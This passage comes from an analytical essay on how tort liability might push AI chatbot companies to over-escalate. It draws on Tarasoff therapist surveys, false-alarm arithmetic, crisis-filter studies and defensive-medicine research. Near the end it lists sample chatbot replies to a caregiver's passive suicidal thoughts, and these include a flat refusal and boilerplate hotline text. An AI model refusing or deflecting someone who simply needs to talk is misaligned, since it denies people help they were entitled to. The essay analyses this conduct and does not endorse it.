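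### Who pays for each mistake

If a missed case ends in a death, the family has a reason to sue and, often, a chat log full of warnings. False alarms rarely lead to lawsuits. A grieving user who gets a hotline number she did not need has no injury worth suing over. Someone the police question over a false alarm has a better claim, but he may never learn who reported him. California also protects people who report a suspected crime from most civil suits, unless they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

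False alarms are also hard to prove. If a company doesn't report a user and he commits murder, the mistake is obvious. If it reports him and nothing happens, he may have been harmless, or the report may have stopped him. The company therefore gets little blame for needless reports and little credit for preventing attacks.

Some false alarms do get noticed. If a court clears the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported, lawyers and journalists will notice the mistake. A company probably bears a larger share of the harm from a mistaken police report than from a needless hotline message. If so, liability distorts decisions about the milder steps the most.

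### What an uncertain standard does

Companies would also have to guess what a court will require of them, such as how alarming a conversation must be before they call the police. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that such uncertainty can push defendants systematically toward too much care or too little, even though a court could turn out to be either stricter or more lenient than they expected.

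Taking more care reduces both the harm a defendant might have to pay for and the chance that a court will hold the defendant liable. Society gains from the reduction in harm, but not from the lower chance of liability, which only shifts the loss to the victim. A defendant may therefore take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

In the model, a defendant chooses how much risk, x, to create. He gains B(x), and other people can expect to lose L(x). The best level of risk for society is x*, where a little more risk would add exactly as much to other people's losses as to his gains. Let q(x) be the probability that a court finds him liable, and suppose he then pays for the whole loss. His expected payoff is B(x) − q(x)L(x). At x*, a little more risk changes it at the rate

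[1 − q(x*)] L′(x*) − q′(x*) L(x*),

where the prime marks mean "rate of change". The expression [1 − q(x*)] L′(x*) measures the temptation to be careless, since he may never pay for the extra harm. The expression q′(x*) L(x*) measures the incentive to be overcautious, since a little more risk makes it more likely that he will face the whole bill. If overcaution wins, he takes more than due care.

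An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows both outcomes:

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance a court finds negligence | Company's expected cost if every victim sues | Company's expected cost if one in ten sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 14 | 15 | 90% | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 14 | 50% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| High | 6 | 9 | 15 | 20% | 7.8 | 6.2 |

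Moderate care is best for society, but if every victim sues, the company prefers high care. It spends an extra $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm because the extra care cuts its chance of losing in court from 50% to 20%. If only one victim in ten sues, the company prefers low care.

Liability could lead an AI company to take too much care or too little. Many victims will never sue, because they don't know that the attacker used a chatbot or because Section 230 might defeat their claim, and this weakens the company's incentive to take care. A very vague standard weakens it too, because extra care hardly improves the company's odds in court when verdicts are close to random.

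The incentive to take too much care also depends on how courts measure damages. Suppose a court demands high care from a company that took moderate care. If the company pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, it pays $1 million rather than $10 million. Calfee and Craswell prove that in their model nobody takes too much care under such a rule, because narrowly missing the standard costs almost nothing. American courts generally award full damages for a death, which favors overcaution, but they also require the plaintiff to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the death. The more strictly courts apply that requirement, the closer the company comes to paying only for the harm its carelessness caused.

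A company could take too much care without escalating too much, by hiring better reviewers who would miss fewer dangerous users *and* raise fewer false alarms. But lowering the threshold for escalation is cheaper and easier to show to a jury. In the *Raine* case, for example, OpenAI's defense includes a count of how often ChatGPT told Adam to seek help. In the model, defendants pay for their own precautions. In practice, users bear much of the burden of escalation, which gives a company another reason to escalate too much.

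### Judging a warning after the attack

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Others learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent.

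LaBine and LaBine found a similar effect for therapists in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (1996). Participants read about a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. The therapist did the same things in every version, but participants who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent. The *Tarasoff* majority said that a wrong prediction is not proof of negligence, but jurors may find that instruction hard to follow.

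Chat logs could make the bias worse. A lawyer can read the most alarming messages aloud in order and finish with the murder. The jury doesn't see similar messages from users who hurt no one.

The company could supply that comparison. If it showed, for example, that 5,000 other users had written equally alarming things that month and that none was known to have hurt anyone, a juror might see why the reviewer had closed the case. But the company would have to protect those users' privacy, and it would be admitting how many alarming conversations it does not act on.

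A company that expects jurors to judge it with hindsight will prepare for a stricter standard than the one in the judge's instructions. In Calfee and Craswell's model, defendants usually respond to a stricter standard by taking more care, but their care increases by less than the standard does.

### False alarms among a million users

No AI company appears to have published a rate for violent conversations to set beside OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal ones. Some users who write about suicide are in no immediate danger and others hide their plans, but suppose that exactly 0.15% of users are truly at risk. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and 98% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 98% of the others alone. Among 1,000,000 users:

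- Of the 1,500 at risk, it flags 1,425 and misses 75.
- Of the 998,500 not at risk, it flags 19,970.

The positive predictive value is 1,425 / 21,395, or 6.7%. That is about 14 false alarms for every real case, but 6.7% is still above the 4.8% threshold. If a false alarm really does only a twentieth as much harm as a missed case, acting on every flag is better than ignoring them all.

Suppose the company lowers its threshold, so that sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 97%. It flags 60 more people who are at risk and 9,985 more who are not, so only 0.6% of the *additional* flags are correct. A company that bore a tenth of the harm from false alarms would accept this change, even though someone who counted all of that harm would reject it. The company could also truthfully tell a jury that it had cut its missed cases from 75 to 15.

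Rarer dangers are far harder to find. If one user in a million is planning a mass shooting, the original detector flags about 20,000 harmless people and has a 95% chance of catching the attacker. About one flag in 21,000 is correct, a positive predictive value of about 0.005%. Acting on every flag would make sense only if a missed case did about 21,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a company that bore only a tenth of the harm from false alarms, a ratio of about 2,100 would be enough. Either ratio is plausible if the step is a gentle question from the chatbot, but not if it is sending the police to 20,000 homes.

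### How well a real filter performs

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis detector made by Verily, a health technology company. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse or violence toward others, and clinicians checked the labels. The researchers then ran the filter on 794 messages from a dataset built by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and compared it with other detectors, including OpenAI's moderation tool. The last column projects the positive predictive value if 0.5% of messages described a crisis:

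| Messages | Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Projected predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's | Verily filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38.3% |
| Verily's | OpenAI tool | 41.9% | 99.9% | 67.8% |
| NVIDIA's | Verily filter | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3.4% |
| NVIDIA's | OpenAI tool | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4.2% |

The Verily filter caught nearly every crisis in both test sets, but it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages in Verily's own set and 14.1% in the other. Verily's set was probably too easy. Its harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance bills and diet, which few detectors would mistake for a crisis, and 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger outright. A chatbot also gets messages from bereaved users, crime novelists and people who use figures of speech such as "my commute is killing me".

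The OpenAI tool missed 523 of the 900 crises in Verily's set, partly because the set included categories the tool was not designed to detect, such as neglect. The two tools' results were closer on NVIDIA's messages. At the same 0.5% rate, the Verily filter would catch about 50 more crises per 100,000 messages than the OpenAI tool and raise about 4,000 more false alarms, though the difference in false-alarm rates could be due to chance. A company worried mainly about lawsuits over missed crises would have good reason to choose the Verily filter.

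In practice, crises may make up much less than 0.5% of messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 6% of the messages the Verily filter flagged would be real crises if it performed as it did on Verily's messages, and about 0.3% if it performed as it did on NVIDIA's.

Errors also accumulate over many messages. If each harmless message has a 0.8% chance of triggering a flag, a user who sends 100 of them has a 55% chance of at least one flag. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, though they probably cluster among people who write about dark subjects. A company that escalated after a single flag would eventually do so for a large share of its regular users.

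Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best detectors will raise many false alarms when crises are rare, so people should check the flags. They tested the filter only on single messages in English and expect it might do worse in longer conversations. Most of the researchers work for Verily, which funded the study.

### Pressures against escalation

Lawsuits over missed cases affect a company's threshold, but so does the cost of human review. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 21,395 flags above, the work would take about 1,780 hours, or 45 people working full time for a week. At the same rate, a company with 800 million users would need about 36,000 people.

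If reviewers were as accurate as the detector and made independent mistakes, they would confirm about 1,350 of the real cases and only 400 of the false ones, which would raise the positive predictive value to 77%. They would do worse in practice, because people often misjudge the same messages as the detector. For the one-in-a-million attacker, the same review would leave about 400 harmless people flagged for each real case.

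The cost of reviewers discourages police reports, which need human judgment, and makes automatic responses more attractive. A company that can't afford to have people read 21,395 conversations can show a hotline number in each one for almost nothing.

Too much escalation can also drive users away. The Raines allege that, to keep users engaged, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from refusing to discuss self-harm. If they are right, the pressure to keep users can outweigh caution, but it looks weaker next to a large settlement. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, a $5 million settlement costs as much as losing about 20,800 subscribers for a year. If one needless escalation in 100 drives a subscriber away for a year, the company could make about two million needless escalations before losing that much. Rivals may be under the same legal pressure, which would leave unhappy users fewer places to go.

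Privacy suits might counter the pressure to over-escalate, because if they succeed, reading users' conversations will become more expensive. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in a similar position. They allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

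However, much of the disputed human review of chats may have nothing to do with danger. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI pays contractors to read chats and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors do not see usernames but can sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI could lose a case about this program and still defend the use of a small team that reads only flagged threats.

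A company may also defeat privacy claims by writing clearer terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying that it might disclose her prompts to third parties. If judges accept that defense, privacy suits will mostly change what companies tell users about monitoring. Europe may be stricter about notice. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. But a company could comply with that rule by telling users about the review.

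Other privacy suits have little to do with escalation. One filed in May 2026 alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). A company could remove the code without changing how it handles threats.

Complaints from police may not stop companies from sending them too many useless reports, as the reporting of child sexual abuse material suggests. Federal law penalizes providers that knowingly fail to report this material and gives them broad protection when they do report it. In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police had trouble identifying the urgent reports because there were so many, and many were poor.

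Banks face a similar imbalance, which the economist Előd Takáts modeled in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If regulators punish banks heavily for failing to report money laundering and lightly or not at all for needless reports, banks report transactions they barely suspect. The extra reports can make investigators less effective because the useful ones become harder to find.

The low number of police referrals that Rijo reports suggests that OpenAI has not reached that point.

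OpenAI's recent changes to ChatGPT fit the concern better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 30 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It is also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even without signs of violent intent in their chats. These limits will affect history students as well as would-be attackers. They may still be worthwhile, since most people lose little if they get less detail about an old massacre. The announcement doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the changes, because OpenAI also had public anger and its own ethical concerns to consider.

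### A reason not to look

A duty that begins when a company learns of a danger can also produce the opposite problem, because the company can avoid the duty by not learning of it. Lior warns that an overbroad duty could discourage monitoring altogether. But she expects courts to reject willful blindness, given clear evidence that chatbot users can come to serious harm.

Her reply is strongest against a company that acts blatantly. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If a judge applied that test here, it would cover an executive who switched off a violence detector after reading about the threats it had found.

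Less visible choices would be harder to challenge because they have innocent explanations, such as saving money or protecting privacy. A company could hire too few reviewers, delete conversations quickly, or set its detector to flag only the most explicit threats. Lior expects that, under a duty, companies would probably make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flagged them. That would protect most users' privacy, but it would also let companies control how much they could learn by adjusting the classifier.

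Companies can respond very differently to a duty that depends on what they know. Google searches for child sexual abuse material, although the reporting law does not require it to, and made more than a million reports in 2023. Apple, which had dropped a plan to scan users' photos after privacy objections, made 267. The two companies offer different services, so the law explains only part of the gap, but it let each company decide whether to search.

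The chatbot laws in New York, Washington and Oregon require AI companies to detect suicide risk, but their detection provisions don't cover users who threaten somebody else. A company that wanted to know less about its users would therefore have more freedom to stop looking for threats to others than to stop looking for suicide risk.

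## What the duty did to therapists' practice

Therapists can also avoid learning that a patient is dangerous by steering the conversation away from violence. About a year after the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, Toni Wise surveyed California therapists for a 1978 *Stanford Law Review* article. She found that 16% now avoided exploring whether their patients were dangerous, while 26.8% focused on the question more often. The ruling seems to have caused both changes.

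*Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports her figures alongside the results of its own survey, run ten years later.

### What therapists said they changed

In January 1987 Rosenhan and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to about 1,850 psychiatrists and psychologists in California, and 872 returned it. Many of the answers resembled those Wise had received:

| What therapists reported since *Tarasoff* | Wise's survey | Rosenhan and colleagues |
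|---|---|---|
| More afraid of lawsuits | 55.7% | 49% |
| Discuss dangerousness with patients more often | 26.8% | 37% |
| Pay more attention to minor threats | about 19% | 32% |
| Consult other professionals more | 32.9% | 41% |
| Changed how they keep records | 28.1% | 32% |

The fear was out of proportion to the lawsuits. Only two of the 872 respondents said anyone had sued them under *Tarasoff*.

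About 46% of the therapists said they avoided counseling potentially dangerous patients, but only 40% of those therapists, or about 18% of the whole sample, gave fear of *Tarasoff* liability as even part of the reason. Others said that the work was difficult or that they feared for their own safety, and they would presumably have felt the same without the ruling. The 46% figure therefore probably overstates the support for Justice Clark's prediction that the duty would leave dangerous people without effective treatment.

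About 60% of the therapists also believed that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to talk if they knew a therapist might disclose what they said, but 72% did not think they had ever lost a patient for this reason. Neither figure is very reliable, since patients who hide violent thoughts will rarely tell their therapists that they are doing so.

A more basic problem is that surveys like this ask therapists how *Tarasoff* changed their work, which invites them to blame it for any change they remember. In the survey by Rosenhan and colleagues, about 42% of the therapists who reported their experience had practiced for ten years or less, so they had started after the 1976 decision and had no earlier practice to compare. Therapists also had a motive to exaggerate the harm, because their professional associations had fought the ruling and therapists stood to gain if it was overturned.

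### What therapists thought the law required

Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch reported a better-designed survey in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 1984. They questioned psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas, so they could compare Californians with therapists elsewhere. They also asked about the most recent case in which the therapist had acted to protect someone, because it is harder to give a flattering answer about a particular case.

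California therapists were more likely than those elsewhere to have heard of *Tarasoff*, to think that it required a warning, and to have given one. Therapists everywhere were more willing to protect potential victims in 1980 than in 1975, but willingness to warn grew more in California, which a national change in attitudes cannot explain. The comparison relies on therapists' self-reports, and probably on their memories of 1975.

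Givelber and colleagues also found that the court's 1974 decision, which required a warning, had influenced therapists far more than the 1976 decision that replaced it. Therapists who thought they had to warn gave up other steps that the later ruling allowed, such as seeing the patient more often or changing the treatment.

Yvona Pabian, Elizabeth Welfel and Ronald Beebe surveyed psychologists in four states and reported in 2009 that about three quarters still misunderstood their own state's law. Many believed they had to warn when they did not, or that a warning was their only option when the law allowed steps that would have better protected the patient's privacy.

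Many therapists also did not know the rules that protected them. In the survey by Rosenhan and colleagues, only 30% said they knew of the California statute on how to satisfy the duty, and half of those knew that it required them to notify both the victim and the police. About 15% of those who answered thought that *Tarasoff* covered threats of suicide, although a California court had held in *Bellah* nine years earlier that it did not.

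Some of the unnecessary warnings therefore came from mistakes about the law. Better training could have prevented those without changing the duty.

### Whether therapists warned more

In Wise's survey, 16.7% of therapists said they had warned a potential victim before *Tarasoff*. In a later survey, 39% had done so at least once by 1987, and the share who had warned the police had almost doubled, to 46%. The increase is large, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the later one covered more than a decade of practice under the ruling.

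Warnings were also common before the law required them. About half of the therapists in Wise's survey who had treated dangerous patients had already warned a victim, a victim's family or the police at least once.

Rosenhan and colleagues conclude that the duty largely matched what therapists already believed, since 97.5% said they would or probably would warn a potential victim even without it. Most of these therapists were among the 69.3% who said it would depend on the circumstances, while only 28.4% said they would warn regardless. A legal duty could easily have changed what the larger group did in a doubtful case.

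Their survey contains another hint that the law mattered. Most therapists (62%) said they would not tell a patient's sexual partner that the patient had syphilis, herpes or AIDS. Justice Tobriner had justified the *Tarasoff* duty partly by comparing violent patients to contagious ones, yet most therapists would warn only about violence. Rosenhan and colleagues infer that therapists felt the law bound them only when the danger was violence. But therapists in 1987 may also have been protecting patients from the stigma of AIDS, which could get them fired.

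### Homicides in states with a mandatory duty

Justice Clark predicted that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested this and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5%.

The economist Griffin Edwards had set out his method in an earlier version, part of his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). He used homicide rates for each state from 1981 to 2003 and took advantage of the fact that states adopted their laws at different times. In simplified form, his model is

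log(h) = αm + βd + controls + s + y + error,

where h is the homicide rate in a given state and year. The variable m is 1 if the state required therapists to act and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the state merely permitted them to. The term s captures lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more murders than Vermont, and y captures changes that affect the whole country in a given year. The controls include unemployment, police spending, beer taxes and measures of cocaine use. The model also allows each state its own long-term trend.

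The key estimate, α, is the change in homicide associated with a mandatory law after controlling for everything else in the model. Suppose homicide falls by 10% in states that leave their law alone, but by only 5.5% in a state that adopts a mandatory duty. That state has about 5% more homicides than it would have had if it had followed the others. The method would attribute that 5% to the law, even though homicide fell there too.

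Edwards ran several sensible checks. Patients mostly threaten people they know, so the effect should be larger when killings by strangers are excluded. It was, by around seven percentage points. Laws that came from courts had similar effects to laws that came from legislatures, which makes it less likely that politicians passed the laws in response to rising crime. He also tested for effects on car theft, larceny and robbery, which a duty to warn should not affect. The number of statistically significant estimates for those crimes was about what chance would produce.

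Even so, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental-health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the share is similar in the United States and the whole effect came from such patients, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that homicides by these patients rose by half. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people the laws kept out of treatment. But most of the therapists in the 1987 survey did not believe they had lost any patients because of disclosure.

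The statistics raise other doubts:

- The crack epidemic drove homicide up and then down during the same years, and it hit states at different times. Edwards had to piece together his measure of cocaine use from drug deaths and federal arrests, which may not capture the difference.
- Edwards counted the duty as mandatory in some states where a court had only suggested that it would follow *Tarasoff*. A different count might give a different answer.
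- He controlled for each state's rates of assault and suicide. If the laws changed those rates too, the controls could distort the estimate.
- Economists have since shown that this kind of model can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows. The model then uses some early adopters as a baseline for later ones, although the law is still changing what happens there.

Nobody appears to have published a replication that deals with these problems.

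Edwards also did not test how the laws would cause homicides. He suggests that patients may hide violent thoughts or stay away from therapy, and that therapists may turn risky patients away. If patients' fear of being reported were the main cause, laws that permit but don't require disclosure should also raise homicide, since therapists can report patients under those laws too. Edwards found no clear effect from permissive laws, which fits better with therapists avoiding patients for fear of liability, but his estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter.

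He concludes that states could reduce homicide by dropping the mandatory duty, but one unreplicated comparison with an untested mechanism is weak support for that conclusion. The study does count against the assumption that a duty to warn must save lives, since a large protective effect would be hard to reconcile with his results.

### Suicide and the choice of patients

A duty to warn could also harm patients who threaten nobody, if it damages trust in therapy generally. Edwards examined this concern in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013). Five years later, he and two law professors studied liability for suicide itself.

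About half the states have kept the traditional rule that a suicide is the patient's own act, so a negligent doctor is not liable for it. Some others make an exception only for psychiatrists, and some for all doctors. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, compared the states from 1981 to 2013. Suicides rose by 9.3% where psychiatrists but no other doctors could be liable, while holding other doctors liable reduced suicides by 10.7%.

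Their explanation is that a psychiatrist who fears a lawsuit can decline to treat suicidal patients, while other doctors have less choice about whom they see and can protect themselves only by giving better care. If that is right, the effect of liability depends on whether the person liable can avoid the people most likely to get hurt.

It is plausible that psychiatrists turned patients away, but Dillbary and colleagues inferred this from suicide rates and did not observe it directly. The estimate is also unstable, since another version of *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* puts the increase at 12.8%. Both figures seem large, given that many people who die by suicide have no psychiatrist. As with the homicide research, states that changed their rules may have differed in other ways that affected suicide.

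### Defensive psychiatry in other countries

Surveys from outside the United States ask about liability in general rather than *Tarasoff*, but they give more detail about what frightened psychiatrists do.

Italian law imposes something similar to a broad duty to protect. Psychiatrists have a "position of guarantee", an obligation to stop patients from harming themselves or others, and courts can convict them of a crime if they fail. Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues (2023) surveyed 254 Italian psychiatrists in *Vox clamantis in deserto*, and 153 (60.2%) said they practiced defensive medicine with at least half of their patients.

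About 54% of respondents said they advised hospitalization for at least half of their suicidal patients even when the patient's mental state did not warrant it, and 34% said they did the same for patients who reported violent intentions. Sixty-two percent said they had required compulsory treatment mainly because of their own legal position, though most of them had done so with only a few patients.

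*Predictors of Defensive Practices among Italian Psychiatrists* (Morena, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2023) found that psychiatrists who had faced a complaint were no more likely to practice defensively than those who had not. The defensive group was younger, averaging 43 years old against 49, and less experienced. Hospitalizing violent patients without good reason also predicted defensive practice, but this finding is nearly circular because unnecessary hospitalization is itself a defensive practice.

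*A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry* (Hassanally, 2022) describes a survey in northern England in which 21% of psychiatrists said they had admitted patients whom they could have treated in the community. Some also kept patients under closer observation than necessary. When asked why, 56% cited complaints against a colleague and only 6% cited a legal claim against themselves, which helps explain why fear can spread without many lawsuits. *Defensive medicine–related practices among child and adolescent psychiatrists in Türkiye* (Hoşoğlu, Önal and Turan, 2026) repeats those figures and adds a new survey.

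In a survey of 203 child psychiatrists between November 2024 and February 2025, 41.4% said they practiced defensively with at least half of their patients. Needless hospitalization was less common than in Italy, with 18% recommending it for at least half of their suicidal patients. But 69% told the family about a child's suicidal thoughts in at least half of cases, even when the thoughts were not active and the disclosure was not clinically justified. Only two of the 203 had ever been sued for malpractice, though half had received a formal complaint.

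None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of how common defensive psychiatry is. The Italian and Turkish researchers recruited volunteers online, partly through social media or messaging groups, and psychiatrists who worry about lawsuits were probably more likely to respond. Some survey items also describe good care. A Turkish psychiatrist who won't medicate a child without a parent present is usually following the law, and closer follow-up of a suicidal patient may be wise whatever the motive. The answers about hospitalization are stronger evidence of defensive practice, because the question was about patients who did not need it.

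### Military hospitals and patients who cannot sue

Surveys can't show what the same doctors would have done without the threat of a lawsuit, but the American military came close to providing that comparison. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied rules under which active-duty patients at a military hospital could not sue over negligent care, while their spouses and children at the same hospital could. At a civilian hospital, everyone could sue.

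When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere, often to civilian hospitals. Active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained a right to sue that their families had always had. Because both groups changed hospitals, any effect of the new building or doctors should appear in both. If treatment intensified more for active-duty patients than for their families, the likely reason is liability.

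Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. One of them explained in *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* that much of the saving came from fewer diagnostic tests. They call the evidence "suggestive", but it is more convincing than a survey because it draws on local hospital closures, whose timing patients did not choose.

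Liability can also reduce treatment. In a second military study, reported in MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, the same economists found that doctors immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more cesarean sections. An operation is more likely than an extra blood test to cause an injury that a patient can sue over. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to order more tests that protect them and perform fewer procedures that might go wrong.

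These studies are the strongest evidence that liability changes care, but the changes were modest, and the studies did not focus on psychiatric patients. They are little help in estimating how often a psychiatrist would report a patient to the police.

### Which changes helped patients

Some of the changes therapists made in response to *Tarasoff* probably improved care. A therapist who asks a colleague about a frightening patient gets a second opinion, which may prevent a needless warning or a missed danger. Asking a patient directly about violence is also reasonable if he has given some sign of it, but it wastes his time when the therapist keeps returning to the subject to protect herself.

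The effect of warnings is harder to judge. In *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, researchers interviewed 46 psychiatric residents in San Francisco, 22 of whom had given a warning. In almost half of the cases, the resident could not reach the intended victim and told the police instead. Almost three quarters of the victims the residents did reach already knew about the threat. The warning added less for those victims than the *Tarasoff* court might have hoped, though hearing from a psychiatrist may have persuaded some to take the threat more seriously.

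A warning doesn't have to ruin the treatment either. Some clinicians argued in the 1980s, in work such as *Unexpected Clinical Features of the Tarasoff Decision* (1983), that a therapist can help the patient by involving him in the warning. The two can discuss his relationship with the person he threatened, and the patient sees someone deal with a potentially violent situation by talking. This is a clinical argument, not a measured result, but it suggests that how a therapist escalates matters as well as the decision to escalate.

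The clearest harms are unnecessary hospitalization, which takes away patients' freedom, and the avoidance of risky patients, which takes away their chance of treatment. Both protect the psychiatrist. But the evidence for how often the *Tarasoff* duty itself caused either is weak. Edwards cites the survey by Givelber and colleagues as finding that psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients involuntarily after the ruling. For avoidance, the best figure is the 18% of Californians who partly blamed *Tarasoff*.

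Other changes may have affected therapists' records more than their treatment of patients. A third of the California therapists changed how they kept records, but Rosenhan and colleagues could not tell whether the notes had become more or less detailed. Either change could be defensive, because a therapist might write down every precaution she took or leave out a threat she decided to ignore.

### From a therapist's practice to a company's policy

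The history of therapists cannot show whether courts will extend the duty to AI companies, because after *Tarasoff* nobody doubted that a psychiatrist has a professional relationship with her patient. It is more relevant to the other steps in the argument, though a company differs from a therapist in ways that matter for each.

The finding that transfers best to AI companies is that liability changes conduct. If doctors adjusted their care in response to a right to sue that few patients ever use, a company facing 37 lawsuits over one shooting will probably adjust too. A large AI company will also know the law better, because it has lawyers who read each statute as it passes, while a therapist in private practice may rely on something she heard at a conference. The company should therefore make fewer of the honest mistakes that led psychologists to warn when they didn't have to, and it should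 notice a legal protection that most California therapists missed.

Personal fear may influence companies less than it influences psychiatrists. An Italian psychiatrist can face criminal charges over what a patient does, and of the 50 in the survey who had faced a complaint, 86% reported considerable anxiety. A corporation mostly risks money and reputation, and its executives may weigh those losses more calmly than a psychiatrist weighs prosecution, so the Italian figures could overstate how a company would react. However, the reviewers who read alarming chats are individuals too, and one who closed the case of a user who later killed someone might be unwilling to close another.

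The surveys' averages come from hundreds of independent clinicians, so they are a poor guide to what a handful of AI companies will do. One company's policy could have a much larger effect than anything in the surveys, or a much smaller one. When a fifth of psychiatrists admit patients defensively, a patient may still find one who doesn't. But if the legal department of a big AI company decides that ChatGPT should give a hotline number whenever a user mentions death, the change reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. A more sensible decision can spare just as many people an unnecessary referral.

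Whether liability would push companies toward more escalation depends on what plaintiffs sue over, as the cesarean result suggests. Suits over what a chatbot said about suicide resemble suits over an operation that went wrong, and they give a company reason to have its chatbot say less. Suits over a failure to alert anyone resemble suits over a missed diagnosis, and they encourage more alerts. A company that faces both kinds could limit its liability by having the chatbot end the conversation early and refer the user to someone else. A user who mainly needs to talk would then lose the conversation and get a referral they may not need.

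A therapist can also, in principle, lose her license for breaching a patient's confidentiality without good reason, while the people who review chats have no such license. In Wise's survey, 26% of therapists thought they should never breach confidentiality, and 8% still thought so in 1987. The therapists' record may therefore understate how readily a company would escalate under the same legal pressure.

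AI companies can also easily avoid risky people, as psychiatrists apparently did in the suicide study. A company can close an account or forbid its chatbot to discuss a subject, and it doesn't have to refer the user to a rival. But the harm from this is uncertain. The studies of homicide and suicide concern people who may have lost treatment from a trained professional. A man who loses access to a chatbot may not have lost anything that kept him or others safe, and if it was encouraging his delusions, he is better off without it. So even if Edwards is right that duty-to-warn laws caused homicides, imposing the same duty on AI companies might not.

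The helpful changes transfer less easily to conversational AI than the harmful ones because far more people are involved. More than half of the therapists in the 1987 survey saw between one and five potentially dangerous patients a year, so consulting a colleague about each of them took a few hours. OpenAI cannot give that much attention to each of the million or more users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it can send all of them a standard message.

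However, an AI company can find out how well its policy is working. Therapists rarely learned whether a warning had been necessary, and experienced therapists felt no better at predicting violence than beginners did. A company could randomly assign similar users to one of two versions of a response and compare how many in each group kept talking or contacted a crisis line. It could also have clinicians review samples of the conversations it had flagged and those it had not.

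OpenAI would still know little about what happened after the user closed the app, and a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain the results. This gap is easier to fill for police referrals, because OpenAI could ask the police what they found in each case. The answers would be incomplete, but at the recent rate of about 200 referrals a quarter, they would cover about 800 people a year, far more than the 22 residents in San Francisco could describe.

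## How chatbots respond to distress: refusals and standard hotline referrals

Passive suicidal thoughts are thoughts of being dead, or of not waking up, without any intention to act on them. A chatbot that over-escalates is likely to do so here, because the words sound alarming and the person may be in no immediate danger. Suppose a woman writes: "I've been looking after my mom for two years and I'm worn out. Sometimes I wish I just wouldn't wake up. I'm not going to do anything." A chatbot could respond in at least four ways:

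| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't talk about this." |
| Crisis-resource boilerplate | "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. You are not alone. If you are in crisis, call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline." |
| Referral fitted to the person | "Two years is a long time to do this alone. Your county may have a respite program that sends someone to sit with your mom. Please tell your doctor about these thoughts too. If they get worse at night, you can text 988 without waking her." |
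| Continued support with direct questions about risk | "That sounds exhausting. When you wish you wouldn't wake up, do you ever think about killing yourself? I'd like to keep talking, whatever the answer is." |

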